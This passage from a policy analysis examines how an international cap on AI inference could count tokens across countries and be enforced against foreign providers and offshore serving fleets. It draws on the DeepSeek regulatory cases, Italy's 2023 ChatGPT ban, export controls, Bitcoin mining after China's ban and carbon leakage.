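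The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone some deadlines, ban more practices and clarify its scope. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, still describes the amended Act as applying to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market.

The Act shows that a large jurisdiction is willing to regulate foreign-served AI on the basis of its users and markets, but it is less useful as a model for a quota. Its duties mostly concern documents, risk assessments and warnings, and a company can satisfy two governments with much the same document. Under a quota, however, a token counted against one country's allowance should not also count against another's. The Act's duties for a model also begin when the model enters the market and stay the same however many requests Europeans send, whereas a limit on use would need an ongoing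 count.

### Chip caps and use caps

If the agreement caps installed chips instead of tokens, the host rule works almost automatically, because a chip is in one country at a time and an inspector can count it even when it is switched off. The home-state rule is also possible, with A counting every chip that Company A controls anywhere, but A's inspectors would need N's permission to check the chips in N.

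The user rule works poorly with a cap on chips. Suppose A has 1,900 chips that can each generate 100 million tokens a day and are busy half the time, so they produce A's 95 billion tokens a day. To divide the chips by where the users are, the parties would have to assign 1,200 to A, 400 to N and 300 to B, in proportion to the 60, 20 and 15 billion tokens that users in each state receive. But the same chip may serve users in all three states within a second, and the proportions change through the day. The parties could calculate them only from records of use, and if they had those records, they could cap use directly.

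A cap on use can follow the user, the provider or the output, because each request can be labelled with all three. It can also follow the chips. But no single participant sees all the facts. According to Lu, the customer knows where it consumes the service and perhaps the name of an API, while the provider may know the model, the chips and the route but disclose only some of this. Lu's method marks each figure as measured, disclosed, estimated or missing, and allows weaker claims when the evidence is weaker. An inference limit could similarly assign a deliberately high estimate to requests without proper records, so that providers gain nothing by withholding those records.

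The parties would also have to agree on a unit. A limit in tokens would treat responses of the same length as equal, even though they can require very different amounts of computing. Lu's formula, fitted to public measurements from two types of Nvidia chip, implies that a response takes about four times as much energy from a model with ten times as many active parameters (the weights used for each token).

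A limit in GPU-hours would reflect the difference but raise another problem, because a chip normally processes many customers' requests together in a batch. In Lu's formula, quadrupling the average batch size cuts the energy per response by slightly more than half. How much a German request adds to Germany's account could therefore depend on how many Brazilians are using the service at that moment. By default, Lu subtracts the power that idle chips would use and divides the rest according to the time spent on each request's tokens. Other conventions are possible, but A and B would have to use the same one.

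### Combining two rules

A treaty can combine the host-state and user-state rules without double counting if it puts them in order. Suppose a request counts against the host state if that state is a party, and otherwise against the user's state. In the example, 95 billion tokens run on chips in A and count there. The other 40 billion run in N for users in A, so they also count against A. The total is 135 billion, with each token counted once. Company A also can't avoid A's limit by moving the chips that serve users in A to N, because those requests would still count against A.

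Reversing the order covers the same requests but divides them differently between A and B. If the user's state comes first, 100 count against A and 15 against B. The 20 for users in N then count against A as the host, so A's total is 120 instead of 135. Presumably A would prefer this order and B would prefer the host state to come first.

One compromise is to split each request equally between the host state and the user's state. The UNFCCC note considered something similar for flights, with the countries of departure and arrival sharing the emissions. A and B would each count 7.5 billion of the 15 billion tokens served between them, but any half assigned to N would go uncounted. That would leave out 30 billion of the 60 billion tokens with either the chips or the users in N.

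The order also works with two kinds of limit. State A could have one limit on the chips in its territory and another on the tokens its users receive from chips in non-party states. Each request would count against exactly one of these limits, and the parties wouldn't have to convert chips into tokens.

A request would still escape the limit if Company A served it to a user in N from chips in N, because neither the chips nor the user would be in a party to the treaty. Only the home-state rule covers such requests, so the treaty could add the provider's home state as a step between the host state and the user's state. In the example, the host rule would then account for 95 billion tokens, the home-state rule for the 30 billion that Company A serves from N, and the user rule for the last 10 billion, which Company N serves. State A could check the 95 billion by inspecting sites on its own territory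 and require Company A to produce records for the 30 billion. It would depend on a foreign company's cooperation only for the 10 billion from Company N.

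## Users in member states who call models served abroad

In the foreign-service case, the engineer in Munich calls a model that a Brazilian company runs on its own chips in São Paulo. Brazil has not joined the agreement, so the company has no duties under it and Germany has no right to inspect the chips. German and EU law still apply to the engineer, the firm that pays for the service, the app stores, the banks and the network operators. Germany can also bargain with the Brazilian company if the company wants German customers.

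### Users and business customers

Germany could forbid people to call foreign models whose providers don't report to any party. Many people would obey because it was the law, and Germany wouldn't need the provider's help. The rule would be hard to enforce against everyone else, because a request is a short burst of encrypted text that police could find only by examining devices or monitoring connections. Users may also not know where a model runs, and a fair penalty would apply only to those who did. The rule wouldn't stop anyone willing to take a small risk of detection, which presumably includes most people with a harmful purpose.

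Several governments have imposed such a rule on their own staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Australia had banned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's chatbot from all government devices, and that South Korean ministries and police had blocked it on their computers. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any tools other companies had built with them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by govt agencies*. An agency must therefore find out which models its suppliers' software uses. It can because it owns the devices and writes the contracts, but a state has no such control over the general public.

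Businesses do have that control over their own staff and suppliers. A government could require them to buy inference only from providers that report to a party, or to report their own imports from invoices and usage logs. Tax authorities already audit firms' purchases, and there are far fewer firms than users. Firms can also use much more inference than individuals. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, as much as about 860 people who each receive ten 500-token answers. A government that wants to reduce total use can therefore achieve a lot by regulating only heavy business users.

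The duty burdens firms that have to trace models through several layers of software and firms that lose a cheaper or better foreign service. It misses employees who use private accounts. It also misses work done abroad, for instance if the Munich firm has its Brazilian subsidiary call the model or hires a consultancy in São Paulo. An output-use rule would cover such work, but the firm would have to ask every foreign supplier how much AI went into its work.

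### Conditions for the foreign provider

Germany could instead let the Brazilian company sell to German users only if it reports their use, stays within an allowance and appoints a representative in the EU. The company has a reason to agree because it earns money from German customers. If it agrees, Germany gets records from the one business that sees every request.

DeepSeek's dealings with South Korea show how this can work. The country's data protection agency questioned the company in January 2025 about its handling of personal data. DeepSeek appointed a domestic agent on 10 February and admitted it had paid too little attention to local law. Five days later it suspended new downloads on the agency's recommendation, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). It resumed them in late April after accepting some of the agency's demands, according to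 the same newspaper's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

Italy got a different response at first. DeepSeek told the country's data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By April 2026 DeepSeek had made commitments to Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, including permanent warnings in Italian about false answers and a promise to invest in reducing such answers (AGCM, 2026).

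DeepSeek gave up little by making these concessions. An inference limit would require a provider to turn away paying customers, so the provider would agree only if its allowance was worth more than the sales it could make by ignoring the rule. Longo points out in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that large American companies tend to comply with European privacy law because they have offices and a lot of business in Europe, whereas a company with neither can defy it. A market-access condition therefore fails to constrain the providers with the least to lose. If a provider refuses and leaves, lawful users lose the service, and the provider's government may challenge the condition under trade law.

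### App stores, payment firms and network operators

If the provider refuses, Germany can turn to the companies that connect it with German users. Apple and Google could remove its app from their German stores. This stops most new downloads with little effort, but the agency in Seoul noted that its measure did not restrict people who already had DeepSeek's app or used the website. Longo describes the same gap in Italy. Business customers who call a model through an API don't need an app, so removing it has little effect on the heaviest users.

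App stores may also refuse to act. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its German apps or meet EU rules on sending personal data abroad. When the company did not comply, the commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. They had to review the notice but could decide whether to remove the app. In August the app was still available and Google said it did not intend to remove it, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

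In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis objects that such notices make app stores the judges of complicated privacy disputes. He would use a binding order, open to appeal, as a last resort against companies that have no EU base and won't cooperate. Such an order would also suit an inference limit better, because the app store would only have to check whether a government had listed the provider.

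Payment firms are the intermediaries with the longest record. The US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 prohibited gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for illegal online bets, and required banks, card networks and other payment firms to adopt procedures to identify and block those payments. The Act did not penalise the people who placed the bets. Most of the companies that took them were abroad, like the Brazilian provider.

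The rule worked best for card payments, because card networks give each merchant a code for its type of business, and a bank can refuse every payment with the gambling code. Cheques and bank transfers carry no such code. The regulators did not publish a list of illegal gambling sites, so payment firms had to judge for themselves, and some refused lawful payments to be safe. After New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, many banks still declined its residents' card payments to licensed sites.

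The Act mainly changed which companies served American gamblers. PartyGaming, a large poker company listed in London, left the US market as soon as the president signed the Act. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and won many of its customers. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of those two companies and of a third, Absolute Poker, alleging that they had disguised gambling payments as ordinary online purchases. The government also seized the sites' internet addresses. The case forced the three companies out of the US market, more than four years after the Act became law. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

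Payment controls would probably work better against large-scale inference than against occasional use. Customers pay $50 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Microsoft's cloud. At that price, 10 billion tokens a day would cost $500,000 a day, and even at a tenth of that price the bill would be more than $18 million a year. A company would find it hard to hide payments that large from its auditors. A person who receives 5,000 tokens a day would owe 25 cents a day at the full price, and the provider might charge such users nothing, which would leave no payment to block. Gambling sites can't avoid payments this way because they have to collect stakes and pay out winnings.

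Network operators can block a provider's website, app and API together, but they need a legal duty to do so. Longo reports that the Garante wrote to an association of Italian internet providers about DeepSeek, but the association's members blocked nothing because no law required it. Italian law did require them to block illegal betting and pirated football. A party to an inference limit would have to extend its blocking law to AI services before the limit took effect.

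Network blocks can also hit unrelated services, because many websites share the same delivery companies and internet addresses. OONI, a non-profit that collects measurements of blocking from volunteers around the world, gives an example from Spain in *Measuring Internet Censorship*. Spain intermittently blocked parts of the web by targeting the infrastructure of Cloudflare, a delivery company, because sites that streamed football used it. Blocking a foreign AI provider that receives requests through a large cloud company's gateway would present the same problem.

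Even strict national controls leave some access. China blocks ChatGPT, and leading American providers refuse Chinese customers. Yet in June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about grey-market "relay" services that sell access to foreign models (Jiang 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

Recent data on blocking mostly cover whether people can reach a service, not how much they use it. Voidly (2026), a monitoring group that uses OONI's data, examined 3,604 tests of five web addresses belonging to ChatGPT, OpenAI, Claude and Gemini over two weeks in April 2026. It classified 50 as blocked and 183 as showing interference, together about 6% of the tests, in 23 of the 74 countries covered. A government can't work out from these figures what share of requests a block would stop, because a user whose test fails may reach the service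 another way, switch to a different model or give up.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

The best evidence on how people respond to losing an AI service comes from Italy. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy from 1 April. It restored access about four weeks later, after making changes to address the authority's privacy concerns. OpenAI carried out the block itself, which is more cooperation than a member state could expect from a company that rejects its rules.

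Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They recorded whether each user had any productive activity on each of four working days before the ban and four after it. They then compared the change in Italy with that in the other three countries, which removes the effect of changes common to all four.

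Italian programmers' overall output did not change significantly. The one clear decline was in closing "issues", which are bug reports or requests for improvements. The daily chance that a user closed one fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%. Programmers with newer accounts became slightly more productive without ChatGPT. Their daily chance of recording any output rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that less experienced users had been losing time to wrong answers they could not easily detect, but add that ChatGPT may simply have distracted these users.

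*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, reported a more dramatic result, which still circulates. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and the daily chance of a release in that group was only 2.4% to begin with. Three other measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change. The 2024 version, which replaces this one, has more than four times as many users.

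*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Productivity, measured as the number of new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. The least experienced quarter of users lost the most, about 15%. The two studies disagree about whether ChatGPT helped or hindered beginners. Some of the disagreement may come from how they define a beginner and how long a period they cover, since four days is short for a software project.

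Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for evasion. They used trends in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched Google for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, without the ban. On the first working day, searches were 52 points above that estimate on an index from 0 to 100, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of people using one type of connection to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while use of the standard type barely changed. Searches measure interest rather than use, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN connections. They also note that many employers prohibit such tools on work devices.

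Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out VPNs as a source of error by repeating their analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have adopted one, and got similar results. But search data suggest that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, so some people may have been evading the ban even in that first week. If many Italians kept using ChatGPT, both studies would underestimate the effect of losing it.

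Neither study measured how many requests stopped, which the designers of an inference limit would need to know. The ban also covered only ChatGPT. Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, so some of them probably switched from one foreign-served model to another. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. Programmers now give whole tasks to AI agents, so a similar ban today would probably disrupt their work more and give them a stronger reason to evade it.

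### Capping total use or containing a dangerous model

Whether such leaks matter depends on the limit's purpose. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that users in state A receive 100 billion tokens a day, including 10 billion from Company N in a non-party. If A's measures stop 80% of those imports, 2 billion tokens remain uncounted, or 2% of the original total. The 80% is an assumption, not a result from Italy. A could estimate the remainder from surveys and payment data and lower its domestic allowance by the same amount. It could also focus on business customers and tolerate evasion by individuals, because most people's use is small.

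But the leak could grow as customers facing a strict limit at home switch to Company N. If N's sales to users in A would have risen to 50 billion tokens a day without these measures, the measures would still let through 10 billion. A might then have to tighten them to keep its total use where it was.

If the parties want to keep everyone from using a particular model because it could help someone design a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, even one agent running it might be too many. The same 2 billion tokens would be enough to run more than 460 agents continuously at 50 tokens per second. Lowering the domestic allowance would not help, because cutting harmless requests to other models doesn't make up for a dangerous request to this one. Duties on companies would also miss the people of most concern, who have reason to hide what they are doing and may need only a few answers.

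Whether a block works when a user switches services also depends on which of the two aims it serves. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so if Germany blocked DeepSeek's own service, a German company could run one of them in Frankfurt instead. The block would succeed if the aim were to cap total use, because the inference would now count against Germany's limit, but it would fail if the aim were to ban a dangerous model, because the company would still be running it.

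Even if every party blocked the dangerous model completely, people in Brazil could still use it to cause harm in Germany. Only the provider or a government with authority over the provider can withdraw the model from all its users. Controls on German users could at most reduce the number of people with easy access while the parties sought Brazil's cooperation.

### The burden on lawful users

The main objection to these controls is that they burden many people who have done nothing wrong in order to restrict a few. They also affect speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers", and allows restrictions only if they have a basis in law and are necessary for aims such as national security or public order. An answer from a foreign model arguably counts as such information. A government that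 has built a system for blocking foreign AI services could later use it against models whose answers it dislikes.

One reply is that an inference limit restricts the amount of computing, not what anyone says, and that the engineer in Munich could ask the same question of a model that counts against Germany's limit. This is reasonable for most programming questions, but weaker for politics or history, where models from different countries can give different answers or refuse different questions. It is also weaker for speakers of a small language, who may have no domestic substitute.

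Defenders of a limit can also choose less intrusive controls. If the aim is to cap total use, the duties could fall on providers and large business customers, and private users could keep their access to foreign models. Where the state blocks a service, it could issue a public order that names the service and expires after a fixed period, and the provider and its users could challenge the order in court. This would avoid some of the problems in the gambling and DeepSeek cases, where private companies had to decide what was illegal. But it would not prevent collateral damage like that in Spain, and a court may act too late for a firm that depends on a blocked service.

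These replies are most convincing for a cap on total use, which can still work if milder controls let some use through. A government has a much stronger reason to restrict access to a dangerous model, but doing so requires much stricter controls. To close the remaining gaps, the government would have to monitor connections or restrict VPNs, which companies use for security and journalists use to protect their sources. These measures would burden lawful users every day, and a determined person might still reach the model.

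## Providers that move their serving fleets offshore

A government has much more authority over its own companies than over a Brazilian one, but its own companies can move their chips abroad. Once the Californian company in the offshore-fleet case serves its German and American customers from São Paulo, those requests don't count toward any limit under a host-state rule.

Economists define the leakage rate as the rise in an activity outside the restricted area divided by the fall inside it. Suppose Company A stops serving 60 billion tokens a day from chips in state A because of the limit, and serves 45 billion of them from state N instead. The leakage rate is 75%, and total inference falls by only 15 billion tokens a day. The calculation includes only activity that moves because of the limit. A data centre that the company would have built in N anyway, for the cheap power, isn't leakage,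 so the locations of data centres aren't enough to calculate the rate.

The argument that offshore serving would defeat an inference limit has four premises:

1. A provider can get enough chips in a non-party.
2. It can find power and buildings for them there.
3. It can move its model's weights there.
4. The profit from moving exceeds the cost.

If all four conditions hold for most of the industry, a host-state limit would do little more than change where models run. A limit meant to keep a dangerous model out of use would fail if they held for just one company.

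### Getting the chips

The parties might control the supply of chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. If the parties refused to sell chips to non-parties, a provider would have few other places to buy them.

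But the provider may not need to buy any chips, because it can ship the ones it already owns in Virginia to São Paulo. Current US rules make this easier for an American company than for a Brazilian one. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the US government fears that chips sent there will end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the requirement excludes shipments to qualifying users with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, which the exporter only has to report. American ownership is a reasonable safeguard against diversion to China, but it doesn't prevent an American company from escaping an inference limit. The parties would have to close the exemption or make it conditional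 on counting the inference.

The United States once planned to restrict its companies' foreign fleets directly. According to CSIS, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required American companies to keep at least 50% of their AI computing in the United States and 75% in the United States and 18 allies combined. They could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group, so a company with a million chips could have placed at most 70,000 in Brazil. CSIS expected Oracle's $6.5 billion of investment in Malaysia to exceed the 7% limit. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule repealed most of it.

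Smuggling could supply a small fleet. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $25,000 per H100, the price that CSIS's figures imply, that would buy about 120,000 chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s. A well-known company could hardly run its main service on smuggled chips unnoticed, but 120,000 would be more than enough to run one dangerous model.

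### Power, buildings and time

Countries other than the United States and China have little of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the American share of GPU cluster performance at about three quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15%, leaving roughly 10% for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centres will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It assumes that countries outside Europe, China and the United States will together have about 11% of the world's AI computing by the end of the decade.

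Figures for data centres of all kinds look more favourable to a provider that wants to move. The *Global Data Center Report* (2026) from IDCA, an industry body, gives a world total of 67.7 GW. The United Arab Emirates leads the Gulf with 476 megawatts (MW) in operation, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026).

| Place | Power | What the figure covers |
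|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.2 GW | All data centres, 2026 |
| China | 8.5 GW | All data centres, 2026 |
| Rest of the world | 30.0 GW | All data centres, 2026 |
| Europe | About 2 GW | AI data centres, expected by the end of 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.48 GW | Data centres in operation, 2026 |
| Malaysia | About 3.5 GW | Projection for 2027, made in early 2025 |

Most of the 30 GW in the rest of the world supports websites, company databases and other ordinary computing, in buildings that may not suit AI chips. Malaysia is an exception. CSIS reported that nearly half of Malaysia's projected capacity was designed for advanced Nvidia hardware, though Chinese companies planned to rent much of the country's space.

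The gap would slow a large move. A fifth of American AI capacity is about 15% of the world's total. The countries that had 10% in May 2025 would have needed two and a half times the capacity they had to absorb it, and many of them would probably be parties too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, which is about twice the operating capacity of the United Arab Emirates. Those times don't include finding land and getting permits.

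But a provider that expected a strict limit could start building in Brazil while governments negotiated the treaty, which takes years. American companies already operate about half of foreign data-centre projects by investment value, as Richardson and colleagues found. The second premise is therefore true immediately for a small fleet and could become true for a large one within a few years.

### Moving the model

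At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Amazon and Microsoft already run closed models in many countries through their global routing services. Only a legal control could make the third premise false.

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued by BIS, the US agency that runs export controls, created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to many destinations. American law would also have covered the weights of models trained abroad if the data centre that produced them used controlled American chips, even after someone fine-tuned the model.

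Even with full enforcement, 4E091 would not have stopped the Californian company. An exception let companies based in the United States and the listed allied countries keep weights almost anywhere except China and other states under a US arms embargo, provided the facility met security requirements. The rule was meant to keep powerful models away from rivals, and an American company's well-guarded copy in São Paulo was compatible with that. The United States never enforced 4E091, and the rule of November 2026 removed it.

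On 16 October 2026, China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps, APIs or other online software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, and Chinese companies that operate their own computing centres abroad would get simplified licensing. The consultation ended on 15 November. Exporters must register certain transfers until the government issues the final rules.

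*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from a Chinese news magazine, gives the draft's criteria for large models. A model would need a licence if it used at least 10^26 operations of computing, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, meets the parameter threshold and is closed, so the controls would apply to it. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are also large enough, but the controls would not cover their open-source versions. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service.

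| What the company does | US rule of January 2025, never enforced | US rules since 19 November 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves foreign users from chips at home | Not covered | Not covered | Exempt |
| Copies an unpublished model to its own data centre in a non-party | Allowed for companies from listed countries if the facility is secure | No classification for weights | Licence, with a simplified procedure |
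| Runs a model whose weights are already public | Exempt | No classification for weights | Exempt |

The second row matters most for offshore fleets. If China joined an inference limit and kept its draft rules, a Chinese provider would need permission to serve an unpublished model from São Paulo. The government could refuse, or require the provider to report the tokens it served there and count them against China's limit. Simplified licensing would weaken this check, because it is meant for companies that run their own data centres abroad. The United States has no equivalent check on weights today and would have to create one, or rely on its authority over the company and its chips.

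The API exemption also makes sense for an inference limit under a host-state rule, because the rule already counts the requests a provider answers from chips at home. Licensing every foreign API customer would take a lot of work and would not stop any provider from moving its fleet offshore.

Requiring a licence to move weights would still leave gaps. The company could train its next model in Brazil, and the licence requirement would not apply because the weights would never have been in the United States. To cover that model, a party would need something like the American rule on models trained with controlled chips. Copies already abroad when the limit takes effect would need separate treatment. The home state would also still need the company's records, because a licence is a one-time decision and the number of requests changes every day.

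### Whether moving would pay

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. At an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, running the site at full power would take about $53 million of electricity a year, so the delay would cost as much as nearly ten years of power. Companies should therefore be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year earlier.

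The United States and the United Arab Emirates top Carnegie's ranking of countries by competitiveness for data centres, largely because big projects move fastest there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A limit that left American chips idle would have a similar effect, and a permanent limit would be worse. Even a fairly mild limit could therefore change where companies build.

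These estimates apply to new sites. A provider that moved an existing fleet would still have to pay for its old buildings and power contracts, and its chips would earn nothing in transit. It might also lose customers who want their data processed at home. More importantly, the fourth premise, that moving frees the company from the limit, is false under a home-state rule. The company might still save money on power, but it would get no extra allowance, and the United States could fine it or prosecute its executives if it hid the requests.

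The company could respond by changing its home state, but China has shown that a government can make this difficult. Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, as 荣 recounts. In August Manus said it would remain independent. The case suggests that moving abroad may not end a government's influence over an AI company, although China only blocked a sale and did not try to control where Manus ran its software.

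### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

The closest natural experiment is China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Miners run specialised computers that make vast numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the Bitcoin network pays for successful guesses in new coins. The network's total guessing speed, or hashrate, shows how much mining is happening worldwide. Like inference, mining uses chips and electricity to produce something that people can send anywhere over the internet.

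The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked where bitcoin miners were, using data from four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work. The pools covered about 37% of the network (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). The table combines the centre's shares with a more recent estimate from an industry data service, which uses different data (Philpot 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*).

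| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, which suggests that most Chinese miners switched off at about the same time. According to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), it recovered by 20% over July and August, partly because some of the Chinese machines were running again abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the network climbed from a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June (an exahash is a quintillion guesses) to 194 on 21 December, close to its level before the ban. It set a record of 248 in February 2022. After six months,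 the ban had almost no remaining effect on the total amount of mining.

The ban can't explain the whole shift, since China's share had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before it. Some of the added capacity in the United States probably came from new machines that companies would have bought anyway.

Some of the exodus also never happened. China's reported share of mining was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites within a month. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining in secret, using VPNs or other proxies to appear to be abroad. Germany and Ireland together had 9.2% of reported mining in August, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. By January, after China's share had reappeared, their combined share had fallen to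 5.0%.

Hidden Bitcoin mining has continued in China since the 2021 ban. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) reports that China had 14% of the world's mining in November 2025, and that miners were using cheap electricity and surplus data-centre space in provinces such as Xinjiang. Five years after the ban, the authorities are still closing sites in Xinjiang. A party to an inference limit could similarly lose track of chips on its own territory as well as those that leave.

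Kazakhstan's experience with cryptocurrency mining shows that a host country may not stay welcoming. Mining there peaked in October 2021. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown followed, and the government raised taxes on miners, pursued unregistered ones, and later rationed miners' electricity. Ethiopia, another popular destination, froze new mining permits in 2025. A non-party that attracted AI companies could run short of power in the same way.

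### Why AI servers would move more slowly

A mining machine draws a few kilowatts, uses fans for cooling, and works independently of other machines over an ordinary internet connection. Chinese miners were used to moving their machines. Many took them from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the rainy season's cheap hydropower, and Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season.

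An AI server is much harder to install than a mining machine. CSIS describes facilities that can supply up to 130 kilowatts to a single rack, about as much as 40 mining machines use. Racks this dense need liquid cooling. The largest models also don't fit on one chip, so the chips that share a model need very fast connections between them. A provider couldn't move such racks into an empty warehouse and start serving customers a week later. It would also face export controls on the chips that are far stricter than any miners faced in 2021.

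AI services need a steadier supply of power, too. Philpot quotes an executive at Luxor, a mining services company, who says miners can shut down instantly when electricity is scarce, which AI sites can't yet do. Miners could tolerate Kazakhstan's power cuts at some cost, but a company that runs hospital software or customer support would lose its customers.

Bitcoin mining sites could give AI companies a start because they already have land and a grid connection. Publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. Paraguay's mining machines ran at about 44 exahashes per second in mid-2026. If they use about 20 joules per trillion hashes, typical of recent models, they draw around 0.9 GW, nearly twice the operating data-centre capacity of the United Arab Emirates. An AI company could take over some of that power supply,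 but it would still have to build the cooling, the network and most of the building.

The two industries also earn money differently. The Bitcoin network pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines are running, so when Chinese miners switched off, the remaining machines earned more, which encouraged miners elsewhere to replace nearly all of the lost capacity. AI providers depend on customers, many of them businesses in party states that a regulator can inspect. If a limit raised prices, some customers would use less AI instead of finding a supplier abroad. The speed of the Bitcoin move is therefore better treated as an upper bound for AI than as a forecast.

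### Leakage under climate policy

Researchers have both forecast and measured leakage from climate policy. The forecasts come from models of world trade that economists run before a policy takes effect. In 2012 Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum compared twelve such models of a carbon limit in richer countries. The models predicted that higher emissions elsewhere would offset between 5% and 19% of the cuts, or 12% on average.

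Observed results vary more. In 2019 Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan reported no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing. The market was a mild test because carbon prices were low for much of the period and governments gave factories many of their emission permits for free. In 2015 Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol had increased the carbon in their imports from countries without targets by around 8%. This is a change in trade, not a leakage rate, but it shows that some production moved or grew abroad.

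Leakage was much higher in electricity. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2018 that, under a carbon market among states in the north-eastern United States, increased emissions from power plants in nearby states had offset roughly half of the reduction in participating states. Those plants and the power lines already existed, so buyers could switch suppliers without waiting for new construction. A steelmaker that wants to avoid a carbon price has to build a steelworks elsewhere or find one with spare capacity.

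While chips in non-party states had spare capacity, inference would leak the way electricity does, because a provider could send requests to them within seconds. Once those chips were full, further leakage would depend on new data centres, just as leakage in heavy industry depends on new factories. More leakage would require a stricter limit. To reduce total inference by 20 billion tokens a day, state A would have to cut about 23 billion at home if 12% of the cut moved abroad, and 40 billion if half did.

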